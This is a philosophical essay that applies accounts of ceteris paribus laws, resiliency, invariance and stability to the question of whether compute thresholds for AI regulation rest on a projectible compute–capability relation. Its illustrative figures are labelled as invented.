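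Earman and Roberts hold that ceteris paribus laws are not laws. They think that fundamental physics aims at strict laws, and that elsewhere "ceteris paribus" marks a "work in progress", in which scientists have found something that is mostly right in loosely described circumstances and hope to find a precise generalisation close to it.

Earman, Roberts and Smith also argue that to get a prediction from a ceteris paribus law, a scientist has to assume that other things are equal. If the scientist can check this assumption, it can go into the law as an explicit condition, and the phrase "other things equal" is no longer needed. If the scientist cannot check it, the test depends on an untestable assumption. In their view, "other things equal, smoking causes cancer" expresses no definite proposition, but an oncologist can supply the findings behind it. For instance, smokers are more likely than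 non-smokers to have lung cancer, and some compounds in tobacco smoke make normal cells cancerous at a higher rate in the laboratory. Researchers can test each of these findings, and a doctor who relies on them loses nothing by dropping the general statement.

Earman and Roberts give the general form of such a replacement:

In population H, P is positively correlated with S across all sub-populations that are homogeneous with respect to V₁, …, Vₙ.

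P and S are the two quantities of interest, and V₁ to Vₙ are the other factors the researchers controlled for. In one example, a study of farming societies between 1948 and 1970, P is how politically active the cultivators were, S is their economic relations with non-cultivators, and one controlled factor is whether progressive urban parties were close by.

Lange (2002) replies in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* that explicit terms depend on shared understanding just as much as vague ones. He discusses the chemical law that a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms randomly replace aluminium atoms in it, and polyoxyethylene is another because its chain molecules can have any length. A chemist might replace "unless the compound is like ruby or polyoxyethylene" with the more precise "unless it is a network solid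 or a polymer". But the precise proviso misses DNA, which the vague one correctly covers. DNA is strictly neither a network solid nor a polymer, yet its proportions vary for the same kinds of reason: its length varies, and some of its units can replace others.

Lange accepts that some provisos are empty. He imagines a runner who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile, other things equal, except on a muddy track or with an injured leg "or something like that". The runner then fails on a dry track, in good health, and blames the date, the third Sunday in March. Nothing about the date resembles mud or an injury, so the proviso has lost any definite meaning.

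Earman and Roberts's replacement has a different drawback for a regulator, because it describes a correlation only within population H, while a threshold also applies to future models outside H. Their form of statement is right for reporting the evidence, but legislators also need a reason to expect that V₁ to Vₙ will still be the factors that matter in those models.

### Comparative and exclusive provisos

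Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "other things equal", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with a distinction drawn by Gerhard Schurz. The comparative reading requires other factors to stay the same while one varies. For example, "other things equal, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely" compares two states that differ in alcohol. The road may be wet or dry, provided it is the same in both. The exclusive reading requires disturbing factors to be absent. "Other things equal, planets move in ellipses" needs this reading, because even a constant pull from a large neighbouring body would distort the ellipse. The claim about demand and prices needs both readings, because it holds only if supply stays the same and there are no price controls.

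Researchers can test a comparative claim with a randomised experiment, in which they divide a sample at random into two groups, raise the quantity of interest in one and compare the results. Apart from chance differences, the groups will be alike in every other factor, including those nobody has thought of, so the researchers do not need to list what might interfere. The result directly supports the claim only for the population they sampled. The change can also have side effects. For example, a new teaching method may do better than the old one just because its novelty motivates the teachers.

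An exclusive claim requires a list of the factors that disturb the relation, because anyone applying the claim has to find out whether those factors are absent in the case at hand. Earman and Roberts add that a generalisation of this kind is reliable only if the right conditions hold in most of its intended applications, and that "most" needs a definite meaning. They doubt that psychologists or economists can usually provide one. A regulator is better placed to do so, because the models near a compute threshold are few enough to count.

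### What a scaling experiment holds equal

"Other things equal, more training compute gives more capability" is a comparative claim when it comes from a scaling experiment. Researchers train a series of models with different amounts of compute, measure each one in the same way and keep three things the same:

- **Architecture.** All the models share one basic design. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, a survey of the field, report that several other designs often depart from the usual scaling pattern. They include mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.
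- **Data.** The text comes from the same source or the same mixture of sources.
- **Training method.** The researchers use one algorithm to adjust the parameters, and one recipe for choosing its settings.

The training data affect how fast models improve, as well as how good they are. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) studied models limited by the amount of training text. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text is given. From these two properties alone, with no adjustable constants, they predicted the exponent of the scaling law. Their predictions closely matched the results of training two styles of language model from scratch on two very different collections of text.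 A blog post, *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), argues that scaling laws are mainly a property of the data, though its author is "pretty uncertain" about this. Even if the data only partly determine a scaling law, "other things equal" has no definite meaning for that law until someone specifies the data.

A researcher also cannot vary compute on its own. Compute C is roughly 6 · P · D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so using ten times the compute could mean ten times the parameters, ten times the tokens, or about 3.2 times as many of each. These choices generally lead to different results, so the proviso has to state how the developer divides the extra compute. "The same data" can only mean the same kind of data, not the same amount.

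A scaling experiment fits Cartwright's description of a nomological machine well. Researchers fix the arrangement, shield it from changes and run it repeatedly, and the results form a smooth curve.

### Why a legal threshold needs more

Under a compute threshold, officials compare every model with the same number, regardless of who trained it or when. The experimenters held architecture, data and training methods constant, but all three differ between firms and change from year to year. Firms also keep many of their training methods secret.

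Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firm trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival uses only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but its method gets three times as much out of each operation, so its training is equivalent to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP with the first firm's method. The rival's model is more capable, but only the first firm's model is above the EU threshold. Within each firm, more compute still gives a more capable model, so the comparative claim is true of both. The two firms could run any number of scaling experiments separately without discovering that the less capable model is the one above the threshold.

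The threshold therefore depends on the exclusive claim that nothing has made this model's compute unusually productive or unproductive. Evidence for this claim has to come from comparing firms. In Earman and Roberts's form, a suitable finding would be that, among general-purpose models from a given period, compute correlates with test results within groups that have the same release year and type of architecture and a similar source of data.

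Kowalenko, in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, suggests turning such findings into a proviso by replacing "other things equal" with conditions from the regression model that researchers used to interpret their data. A regression model estimates the effect of each factor while allowing for the others. The proviso would then be finite and include only things the researchers had measured, but its weakness is that it would leave out everything else.

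### A list that a regulator could check

A regulator does not need a full theory of why compute leads to capability. Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2018), in *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation*, argue that people can use ceteris paribus laws without understanding the mechanism behind them because they learn markers, which are observable signs of the right kind of system, and cautions about what would stop it from working. Most of us could not explain how a toilet cistern works, but we can recognise one and know that the lever does little until the tank has refilled.

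For a compute threshold, the markers and cautions could take the form of a short list, with the conditions likely to fail first at the top:

| Condition | How a regulator could check it | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The training method is about as efficient as the methods in use when legislators set the threshold | Small training runs with the developer's method, compared with a reference curve | First, because every developer gains by improving its method |
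| The model did not learn from the outputs of a stronger model | Records of where the training data came from | Early, because this is a cheap way to gain ability |
| The model's ability comes from its training, not from documents it looks up or long computation while in use | Tests with and without these aids | Early, because developers can add them after training |
| The architecture is of a type that researchers have studied at several scales | Design documents | Whenever a new design becomes popular |
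| The developer divided compute between model size and data in the usual way | Numbers of parameters and tokens | Gradually, because some developers prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run |
| The data cover many subjects and are of ordinary quality | Samples of the data | Late, because a general-purpose model needs broad data |

In Mitchell's terms, the list ranks the background conditions from least to most stable. The order is a judgement based on incentives, since a condition is likely to fail soon if developers benefit from breaking it and can do so quickly. A regulator with limited staff could check the top rows every few months and the bottom rows much less often.

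If one of the first three conditions fails because a developer finds a better method or another source of ability, the model will be stronger than expected for its compute, and officials should look at models below the threshold. Poor data or a wasteful division of compute instead makes a model weaker than expected, which gives a provider above the threshold grounds to contest the presumption.

### The objection that no list can be complete

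Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, notes that some writers think an exact statement of the conditions behind a ceteris paribus law would be infinitely long. This view goes further than Plutynski's point that people often do not know all the conditions, because it implies that no regulator could write a complete list.

Lange answers that a list can be good enough without being complete. Scientists need to include only factors that occur often enough, and have large enough effects, to matter for their purpose. When they discovered Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays constant, they did not know that the size of the molecules and the forces between them cause small departures from it. The law still served them well at fairly low pressures and high temperatures, for purposes that could tolerate some error. Similarly, an economist need not mention that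 a comet could wipe out the market. By this standard, a regulator can ignore a technique that slightly improves one company's model.

This answer works less well for AI than for gases, because a factor that is negligible now may matter later. A training technique, unlike the forces between gas molecules, can spread from one developer to most of the industry within a year or two. The list of factors therefore needs a date and a schedule for revision.

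The clause could also end with "or anything similar", as Lange's account of DNA would suggest. One recent technique is merging, in which a developer combines the parameters of existing models with little further training. The second condition in the table does not strictly cover merging, since the merged model does not learn from another model's outputs. But merging is similar in the relevant respect, because the model's ability comes from compute used on other models. A regulator could openly give that reason for excluding merged models, and a developer could dispute it, but nobody could give a comparable reason for excluding models that finished training in March.

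An open-ended clause is riskier in law than in science. Earman and Roberts worry that a scientific community could quietly change what counts as interference to protect a favourite claim. An official who can impose fines could do the same, and developers need to know their duties in advance. One solution is to use only the fixed list and the compute figure to decide whether the presumption applies, and to treat "anything similar" only as grounds for reviewing a particular model.

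The regulator can also test the list as a whole by recording every model that met all the conditions but turned out much stronger or weaker than expected from its compute. One such model in several years would be tolerable, but several in one year would suggest that the list was missing an important condition. To find it, the regulator would first look at what those models had in common.

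## Three accounts of what stability is

A regulator can check a list of conditions, but the list doesn't show how much the relation would weaken if one of them failed. That depends on how stable the relation is, and philosophers have defined stability in several ways. Brian Skyrms looks at how much a probability changes when we learn more. James Woodward looks at whether a generalisation still holds when someone deliberately changes its first term. Marc Lange considers whole sets of truths and the circumstances in which all their members would still be true.

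The claim that "a model above 10^25 FLOP is among the twenty most capable" illustrates the differences between the three accounts. This top-twenty claim simplifies the presumption in the EU's AI Act by replacing "the most advanced models" with a specific number of models.

### Skyrms on resiliency

Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, called a probability resilient if it changes little when we take further facts into account. Start with a statement A that has probability q. List other facts that might bear on A, and work out its probability again given each fact and each combination of facts. Then

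resiliency = 1 − max|q − Pr_j(A)|

Here Pr_j(A) is the probability of A given the j-th fact or combination on the list, and "max" is the largest change that any of them makes. A resiliency of 1 means that nothing on the list changes the probability of A. The list excludes facts that settle A by logic alone, such as a model's exact rank when A is the claim that the model is in the top twenty.

For the top-twenty claim, A is "this model is among the twenty most capable", and all the probabilities are shares of the models above 10^25 FLOP. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are twenty such models:

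| Models above 10^25 FLOP | Number | In the top twenty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Released in the past year | 14 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Older | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Older, with parameters that anyone can download | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

If release date is the only fact on the list, the largest change is from 0.8 to 0.5, for older models, so the resiliency is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the list also includes whether anyone can download the model's parameters, the largest change is from 0.8 to 0.33, and the resiliency is about 0.53.

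A longer list can never raise the resiliency, because the formula uses the largest change, and it can make the figure meaningless. Suppose the list included the models' names. Four of the twenty models are outside the top twenty, so learning the name of one of them would reduce the probability from 0.8 to 0. The resiliency would then be 0.2, even if compute were a good guide in general. A regulator therefore has to choose the list before seeing the results, include only facts that could plausibly matter, and ignore very small groups, because a single result in a group of three models changes the share by a third.

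Resiliency is how steady a probability stays as we learn more, which is different from strength, or how high the probability is. A fair coin has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, and learning who is tossing it or how it landed yesterday does not change that. The probability is perfectly resilient even though it gives little help in predicting the next toss. Mitchell describes the variation that Skyrms allows as variation in strength, but the formula measures resiliency. A rule that is correct for 95 per cent of models overall but only 40 per cent of one class has more strength than the top-twenty claim but less resiliency.

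The figure is useful for screening because it shows how much worse the threshold works for the class of models it suits least. But it does not show that compute made any of the models capable, since a probability based on the electricity used in training might be equally resilient.

### Woodward on intervention

Woodward's account is meant to separate such cases. He calls a generalisation invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on its first term. He defines an intervention on X with respect to Y as a process that changes X and affects Y, if at all, only through that change. The process must also not be correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those that lie between X and Y.

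A company would be intervening on compute if it trained a model again with the same staff, methods and sources of data but five times the compute. The second model would have more parameters or more training tokens, but this would still count as an intervention on compute, because developers turn compute into capability through parameters and tokens. Suppose the company instead bought more processors and hired better engineers, and its next model was much stronger. This would not be an intervention on compute, because the engineers may have improved the model in ways that did not depend on the extra processors.

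Woodward's best example of a regularity that is stable but not invariant is that every region of space has background radiation with a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. This holds everywhere because conditions in the early universe produced the radiation in all regions. The temperature in one region is therefore an excellent guide to the temperature in another, but if someone could heat the radiation in one region, the temperature in the others would not change.

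Invariance also has a range, which can be wide or narrow. Woodward explains this with Hooke's law for a spring:

F = −k · X

X is how far someone has stretched the spring, F is the force with which it pulls back, and k is a constant for springs of that type. The law fails if someone stretches the spring too far. It also fails in extreme heat, although temperature does not appear in the formula, and it never fitted some other types of spring. Within its range, we can still use it to work out what would happen if we stretched this spring a little more.

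The range depends on which interventions disturb whatever makes the generalisation true. A spring's internal structure survives moderate stretching but not violent stretching. Woodward makes the same point about Mendel's 50:50 split. Evolution could undo the split, but a change in how common a gene is will not by itself alter the way egg and sperm cells form. Biologists can therefore rely on the split when they work out the effects of such a change.

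Extreme heat is a different kind of threat from overstretching, because it changes the surroundings rather than X. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, uses "stability" specifically for whether a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. The distinction matters for compute because the relation could hold up well under one kind of change and badly under the other. A developer may find that its models improve predictably over a thousandfold range of compute. The relation is then invariant over a wide range, but it could still fail when a rival's new training method changes the background.

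The top-twenty claim is only partly invariant. Suppose that, on the invented scaling curve used earlier, L(C) = 1.7 + 100 · C^(−0.1), a developer's model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and just missed the top twenty. Retraining it with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would put it above the threshold but reduce its loss by only about 0.006, which would probably not change its rank. Using 5 × 10^25 FLOP would reduce the loss by about 0.05, which might change its rank. A large increase in compute can thus move a model into the top twenty, but crossing the threshold has no effect in itself, because the invariant relation is the smooth one between compute and capability.

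The claim also depends on what other developers do. If N models are above the threshold and N is more than twenty, at most 20/N of them can be in the top twenty. With thirty models above the threshold, that is at most 67 per cent, and with forty, at most 50 per cent.

Woodward requires less of a generalisation than a legislator would. To explain the force of one spring, he needs to know only how that spring would behave if someone stretched it differently, not how other springs behave. A compute threshold applies to every developer, so a legislator also needs comparisons between companies.

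### Lange on sets of truths

In *Laws and Lawmakers*, Lange (2009) gives the example of his car, which speeds up at a rate a(x) whenever he presses the accelerator down by x inches on a dry, flat road. He could rely on this relation when teaching his daughter to drive, because he knew what would have happened if she had pressed the pedal further. The relation is invariant in Woodward's sense, but Lange classes it as an accident, since mechanics could have built the car differently without breaking any law of nature.

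*Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood* (Lange 1999) shows that an accident can survive a change that a law does not, so laws don't simply survive more changes than accidents do. Suppose all the wires on a table happen to be copper. If copper had been an insulator, the wires would have been useless, because they would still have been copper. The accident survives this change, but the law that copper conducts electricity does not.

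A better idea is that the laws would still hold under every supposition consistent with the laws. But Lange (1999), in *Why Are the Laws of Nature So Important to Science?*, points out that this uses the laws to choose their own test. One could equally choose the suppositions consistent with George Washington having been the first president of the United States, and some truths would survive all of those. Nobody would think them special for that reason. Lange's solution is to give every set of truths the same privilege:

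A set of truths is stable if every member would still have been true under any supposition consistent with the whole set.

The set must include everything that follows logically from its members, and neither the members nor the suppositions may be about which truths are laws. Lange also requires that the members would still be true in every conversational context and under suppositions within suppositions. For instance, if we had twenty-third-century technology and then tried to push an object past the speed of light, we would still fail.

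Sets that contain accidents tend to fail this test. Lange's example is the truth that no gold cube is larger than a cubic mile. If Bill Gates had wanted a larger one, there might have been one, and his wanting it is consistent with the truth about gold cubes. The set can pass only if it also contains the truth that he never wanted one, which makes the supposition inconsistent with the set. But if Melinda Gates had wanted one, he might have wanted to build it, so the set must also contain the truth that she never wanted one, and it has to keep growing in this way.

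The top-twenty claim has the same problem. It is false as a universal statement because the invented figures include exceptions, but suppose that all twenty models above 10^25 FLOP were in the top twenty. If an investor had paid for five more large training runs, some model above the line might have fallen outside the top twenty. To protect the claim, we would have to add that no investor did so, then that nothing happened that would have led an investor to do so, and so on.

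Lange also gives a general argument that the only stable set containing accidents is the set of all truths. Suppose a set contains the laws and an accident a but leaves out another accident, b, and now suppose that either a or b had been false. This is consistent with the set, since the set does not imply b. For the set to be stable, a would have to remain true in every context, so b would always have to be the false one. It is hard to see why that should be so when a and b are unrelated, such as a fact about matches and a fact about gold. The set of all truths is trivially stable, because no false supposition is consistent with it.

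This is why Lange holds that laws differ from accidents in kind. An accident can survive many suppositions, as the accelerator example does, but the laws as a set survive every supposition that they could survive together. A set either has this property or lacks it. Lange allows for grades among the laws, but not for a gradual series from laws down to accidents. Perhaps, for example, Newton's laws of motion would still have held if the electric force had been different, in which case they would form a smaller stable set inside the larger one.

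### Laws relative to a science's interests

By this test, no generalisation about AI models is a law, and few in biology or economics are. But in his paper on ceteris paribus laws, Lange relaxes the test for sciences that deal in approximations. A stable set may then include statements that are only reliable, meaning close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand, and it has to survive only suppositions of interest to the science.

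He illustrates this with island biogeography, the study of how species spread across separate patches of habitat. Its "area law" is a power law, like the scaling laws of AI:

S = c · A^z

S is the number of species of some group on an island, A is the island's area, and c and z are constants for that group and set of islands. If z were 0.3, for example, an island with ten times the area would have about twice as many species. One explanation is that larger islands are easier for stray animals to find and support larger populations, which are less likely to die out.

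To count as a law of this science, the area law must still be reliable if we suppose that the island of Montserrat had been half as large. If the earth had no magnetic field, life might never have arisen, but the law need not be reliable under that supposition because biogeographers do not study it. The law also need not be reliable if we suppose that many species could navigate as well as aeroplanes do, because this contradicts another member of the set, the claim that animals other than humans cannot navigate almost flawlessly.

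Lange adds that the area law might hold even if some laws of physics did not. For example, if some birds had organs that weakened gravity slightly, small islands would still be harder to find than large ones. He concludes that a science like island biogeography could have laws with their own kind of necessity, independent of physics. He leaves open whether island biogeography actually has such laws, because too many other influences may affect each island.

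A regulator's purposes might be able to take the place of a science's interests. It doesn't matter that they are practical, since Lange mentions planning nature reserves among the uses of the area law. A regulator can also say how much error it will tolerate, which gives "reliable" a definite meaning. And many suppositions about AI are plainly irrelevant to a regulator, such as the supposition that nobody had invented the transistor.

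Lange says that island biogeography can disregard deliberate human intervention because it studies how island species tend to evolve. An AI regulator can't disregard it, because everything it regulates is deliberate human action. Developers change their methods on purpose, and some may do so because of the rule. Suppositions about deliberate action, which a biogeographer can set aside, are often the ones an AI regulator most needs to consider.

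The other difficulty is that a regulator could choose its interests to suit its threshold. If it declared no interest in better training methods, the threshold would look more stable than it is. Lange found the same fault in letting the laws determine the test they must pass. A science's questions exist before any particular generalisation does, and a regulator needs a similarly independent basis for its interests, which the statute can supply. Article 51 names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the EU threshold, so the Commission can't treat suppositions about them as irrelevant.

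The top-twenty claim still fails when the interests are fixed in this way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that legislators want at least 70 per cent of the models above the threshold to be in the top twenty. If there are twenty models above the threshold and ten more are added, the claim breaks, because at most twenty of the thirty, or 67 per cent, can be in the top twenty. A regulator is bound to be interested in the possibility of ten more large models.

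The comparative claim, that a model trained with much more compute than a similar one is more capable, would still hold with the ten extra models, and probably also if both developers adopted a new method. So a regulator's purposes can play the role that Lange gives to a science's interests, but the comparative claim is more likely to be stable than one with a fixed number.

### A difference of degree or of kind

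On Mitchell's continuum, laws and accidents differ only in degree. She credits Skyrms and Woodward with recognising degrees too, but complains that both "want to retain a law/non-law dichotomy". As evidence, she cites a 1980 book in which Skyrms discusses the statement that no gold sphere is more than 100 metres across. Skyrms says it has more "nomic force", or lawlike force, than the statement about the coins in Goodman's pocket, "but less than anything we would regard as a genuine law".

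Skyrms ties this force to how much giving up the generalisation would disrupt our way of thinking. Mitchell replies that the nature of the conditions under which a claim applies makes it hard to give up. Her version is more useful to a regulator. An industry that had built its reporting systems around compute might find it very disruptive to abandon that measure, but the disruption would not be evidence that compute still tracked capability.

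The complaint fits Woodward less well. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward treated lawfulness as all-or-nothing, but he made explanation depend on invariance, which comes in degrees. A year after Mitchell's paper, he wrote that he too wanted to replace the division between laws and accidents. He still separated generalisations that hold under some interventions from those that hold under none. Putting a coin in Goodman's pocket would not turn the coin into copper, so in Woodward's view we can learn nothing about the results of interventions from the statement about the coins, whereas Mitchell's continuum would suggest that we can learn a little.

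Woodward seems right about this, and it is the reason Leuridan borrowed invariance to tell causal relations from others that are just as stable.

Lange's disagreement with Mitchell is deeper, because he thinks that even a very resilient accident is no closer to being a law. His argument is strong for the laws of physics, but it is less clear that he can keep a sharp line between laws and accidents once he allows for special interests. Driving instructors want to know what would happen if a learner pressed the pedal further, not what would happen if mechanics rebuilt the engine. Relative to those interests, the rule about the accelerator might well belong to a stable set. Lange could answer that driving instruction is not a science, but the sciences he has in mind also have limited concerns, and he doesn't say how limited those concerns can be before a science's generalisations stop being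 laws.

If so, the line is sharp once the interests are fixed, but interests can be broader or narrower by degrees. Lange and Mitchell would then agree about most of what a regulator needs to know. But Lange's account, unlike Mitchell's, also requires generalisations to pass the test as a set. A regulator can't show that the compute–capability relation is reliable for its purposes without also stating the facts about data, methods and competitors that the relation depends on, and showing that the relation and those facts would all remain true together.

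### What a regulator would measure

The accounts call for different kinds of evidence:

| Account | Evidence to collect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliency | Compute, test results and a fixed list of other facts for every model above the threshold | The largest shift in the share that are highly capable |
| Invariance | Training runs by one developer at several levels of compute, with everything else the same | The range of compute over which capability responds as predicted |
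| Stability under changed background conditions | The same series of runs with other architectures, data and methods | How far the curve moves with each change |
| Lange's stability, relative to interests | A list of suppositions that the statute makes relevant, and a judgement of what would happen under each | Whether the whole set of generalisations remains reliable |

The resiliency figure is the easiest to obtain, because it needs only a common set of tests and records that a regulator could require providers to submit. It is enough to judge a screening rule for existing models. Its main limitation is that few models are above the threshold. With twenty models, a regulator can compare two or three broad classes but not ten narrow ones.

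A regulator that wanted to cap compute would need evidence of invariance, which costs more to gather. It is unlikely to pay for a series of training runs near the threshold, but it could ask developers for the results of the smaller runs they already use to plan large ones, and compare the predictions from those runs with the finished model.

Nobody can measure Lange's stability directly, because it concerns things that have not happened. The nearest practical equivalent is a stress test, like those bank supervisors use to judge whether a bank would survive a recession. The regulator would write down suppositions such as "ten more companies train models above the threshold" or "a published method cuts the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds", and ask experts what would follow from each. Their answers would partly depend on context. Lange notes that "if I had jumped from this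 window, I would have been hurt" can be right in one conversation, and "I would have put a net below" in another. The regulator would therefore have to specify what else stays the same under each supposition.

A regulator with a small budget could begin with the records and use them to decide which experiments to ask for. In the invented figures, the share falls to one half among older models. The regulator would first need to find out whether those models had dropped in the ranking because newer ones used more compute or used it better. It could do so by asking for smaller training runs with the old and new methods.

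## The argument that a regulation needs a lawlike relation

Records and experiments describe only models that already exist. A critic of compute thresholds could accept all of this evidence and still object that a regulation also covers future models, which may not behave like past ones. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. A general rule applies to models that nobody has built yet.
2. To apply the rule justly and effectively, legislators need a relation between compute and capability that they can project to those models.
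3. Legislators can project only lawlike relations in this way.
4. The compute–capability relation is not lawlike.
5. So a rule based on compute is unjustified.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several critics defend something like its second and fourth premises, but none of those discussed here states the third, and most want to improve or supplement compute thresholds.

### How far the critics go

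Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote the most detailed critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that thresholds "as currently implemented are shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and argued that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing rapidly. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

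These comparisons concern model size, which is only one factor in compute. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22.5 times as many tokens as a 180-billion-parameter model would use about the same compute. Hooker's stronger evidence comes from techniques that improve a model with little or no extra training compute, such as letting it use tools or look up documents.

Hooker associates a single fixed number with "absolutism", the view that some truths apply at all times and in all places. But she accepts fixed thresholds for the birth weight at which babies get extra care and for drivers' blood alcohol, because such quantities follow a predictable pattern. Baby weights, for example, are unlikely to change much in the next ten years. She therefore requires stability over a decade or so, which is a much weaker requirement than a law of nature. She comes closest to the third premise when she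 writes that fixed thresholds "should be motivated by scientific consensus", but scientists can also agree about a regularity that holds only for a time.

She argues in part that fixed thresholds suit quantities that follow a bell curve, whereas training compute is heavily skewed, with a few enormous values. However, a fixed threshold would suit a skewed distribution that never changed but not a bell curve whose centre moved every year, so her objection depends on how fast the distribution changes.

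Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, is mainly about where progress in AI research will come from. It repeats the claim that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training error. A commentary for investors on the essay, *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, adds that a scaling law is "not much of a law" if it cannot predict new abilities.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on Hooker's first essay, sets a higher standard. Its examples of successful thresholds come from medicine and aviation, where there are "clear, well-evidenced, and direct or linear relationships" between the measure and the harm. But a threshold does not need a linear relationship, as long as the risk is clearly greater above it than below it. Cohere acknowledges that compute thresholds have some merit and recommends using other measures alongside them. The company develops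 AI models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them.

The wording of the fourth premise is closest to a summary in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The paper reports that some researchers, including Hooker, regard scaling laws as "based on empirical observation rather than scientific laws" and conclude that a threshold should combine several measures. The paper itself proposes a treaty with a compute threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", while noting that developers and investors rely on them for major decisions. Other critics have different concerns. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, for instance, objects that thresholds give developers one more reason to find ways of using less compute.

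### Projecting to models that do not exist yet

The first premise is true of any rule that fixes a number in advance, but how far ahead legislators have to project depends on how long the number stays in force. Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering perhaps the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index of several measures. She cites as a precedent the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60 per cent of median income and so rises with incomes without anyone amending it.

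A rule that covers the top tenth of each year's models by training compute does not require a forecast of how large future training runs will be. But a developer could not be sure during training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on its competitors' models. The rule would also cover a tenth of the models each year whether none of them or a third of them were dangerous.

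The second premise is harder to dispute, but it applies to every alternative too. A government that leaves small models unregulated is projecting that they will be fairly harmless. A regulator that relies on capability tests has to project from test results to behaviour in the world. Scholefield and her co-authors report that changing a test's wording can significantly change the results, and that a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a non-expert make a weapon. If only laws of nature justified projection, relying on these tests or on Hooker's index would also be unjustified.

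### Whether only laws can be projected

People can project a relation that is not a law in the traditional sense. Brandon argues that contingent regularities in biology project, but only over a limited range, which biologists have to discover. For instance, if biologists find that the surroundings of one plant population favour sexual reproduction, they have good reason to expect the same there next year, less reason to expect it in the next valley, and hardly any reason to expect it in a different species.

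Lawmakers rely on limited projections too. A blood alcohol limit also applies to future drivers and to cars not yet designed. The relation between alcohol and accidents has many exceptions, and it depends on facts about human bodies and vehicles that could change. If most cars drove themselves, the limit might become unnecessary, but few people would conclude from this that it is unjustified now.

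A defender of the argument could reply that "lawlike" means only "projectible", as some philosophers use the word. The third premise is then true by definition, but the fourth becomes the claim that nobody can project the relation between compute and capability at all. The relation's record suggests that people can. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, noted that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Caputo (2025) accepts that scale was the main driver of capability in what he calls the "pretraining paradigm" of the preceding years, and that this made AI development fairly predictable for regulators. He treats the relation as holding during a particular period, much as a biologist treats a finding about a particular population.

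The argument is therefore convincing only if "lawlike" changes its meaning partway through:

| Meaning of "lawlike" | Premise 3: only lawlike relations project | Premise 4: the relation is not lawlike |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, without exceptions and necessary | False | True |
| Projectible to at least some new cases | True by definition | False on the evidence so far |
| Projectible to every case the rule will cover | True, if the rule must work in every case | Depends on the rule and how long it lasts |

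The last row is the version that a regulator has to take seriously.

### Are scaling laws more than observed patterns?

Some researchers would dispute the fourth premise even in its demanding sense, at least for the link between compute and prediction error. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose blog post attributes scaling laws mainly to the data, thinks large collections of text have an almost fractal structure. A few common patterns account for most of what a model can predict, followed by a very long series of rarer and less important ones. A model learns the important patterns first. He compares a larger model to a telescope with a wider aperture, and longer training to a longer exposure, because both bring out finer detail.

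Simple arithmetic shows how this could produce a power law. Rank the patterns by importance, and suppose that learning the n-th pattern lowers the loss by n^(−1.3), where 1.3 is an invented figure. A model that has learned the first N patterns still has an excess loss of about

N^(−0.3) / 0.3

which is the total contribution of all the patterns it has not learned. Millidge assumes that a model ten times as large learns about ten times as many patterns. Since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5, the larger model would have half the excess loss.

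On this account, any sufficiently flexible architecture will follow a power law when developers train it on natural text, so the law does not depend on one company's design. The breadth of the evidence supports this. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) notes that researchers have found power laws in image, audio and language processing, with many kinds of model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the relation has held as model size grew by six orders of magnitude, which suggests "fundamental properties of how neural networks learn".

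The form of the law is more general than the numbers in it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite exponents for compute between −0.07 and −0.35. If we ignore the floor on error, ten times the compute therefore removes only about 15 per cent of the error in some tasks and 55 per cent in others.

The exponent for compute also depends on two others, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains. Suppose that the loss from having too few parameters falls in proportion to P^(−α), and the loss from having too little data falls in proportion to D^(−β). A developer that divides its compute between the two in the best way then gets an excess loss proportional to

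C^(−αβ/(α+β))

If α and β are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, and ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the excess loss. A developer that divides its compute badly gets a smaller improvement, so the law for compute depends on competent planning.

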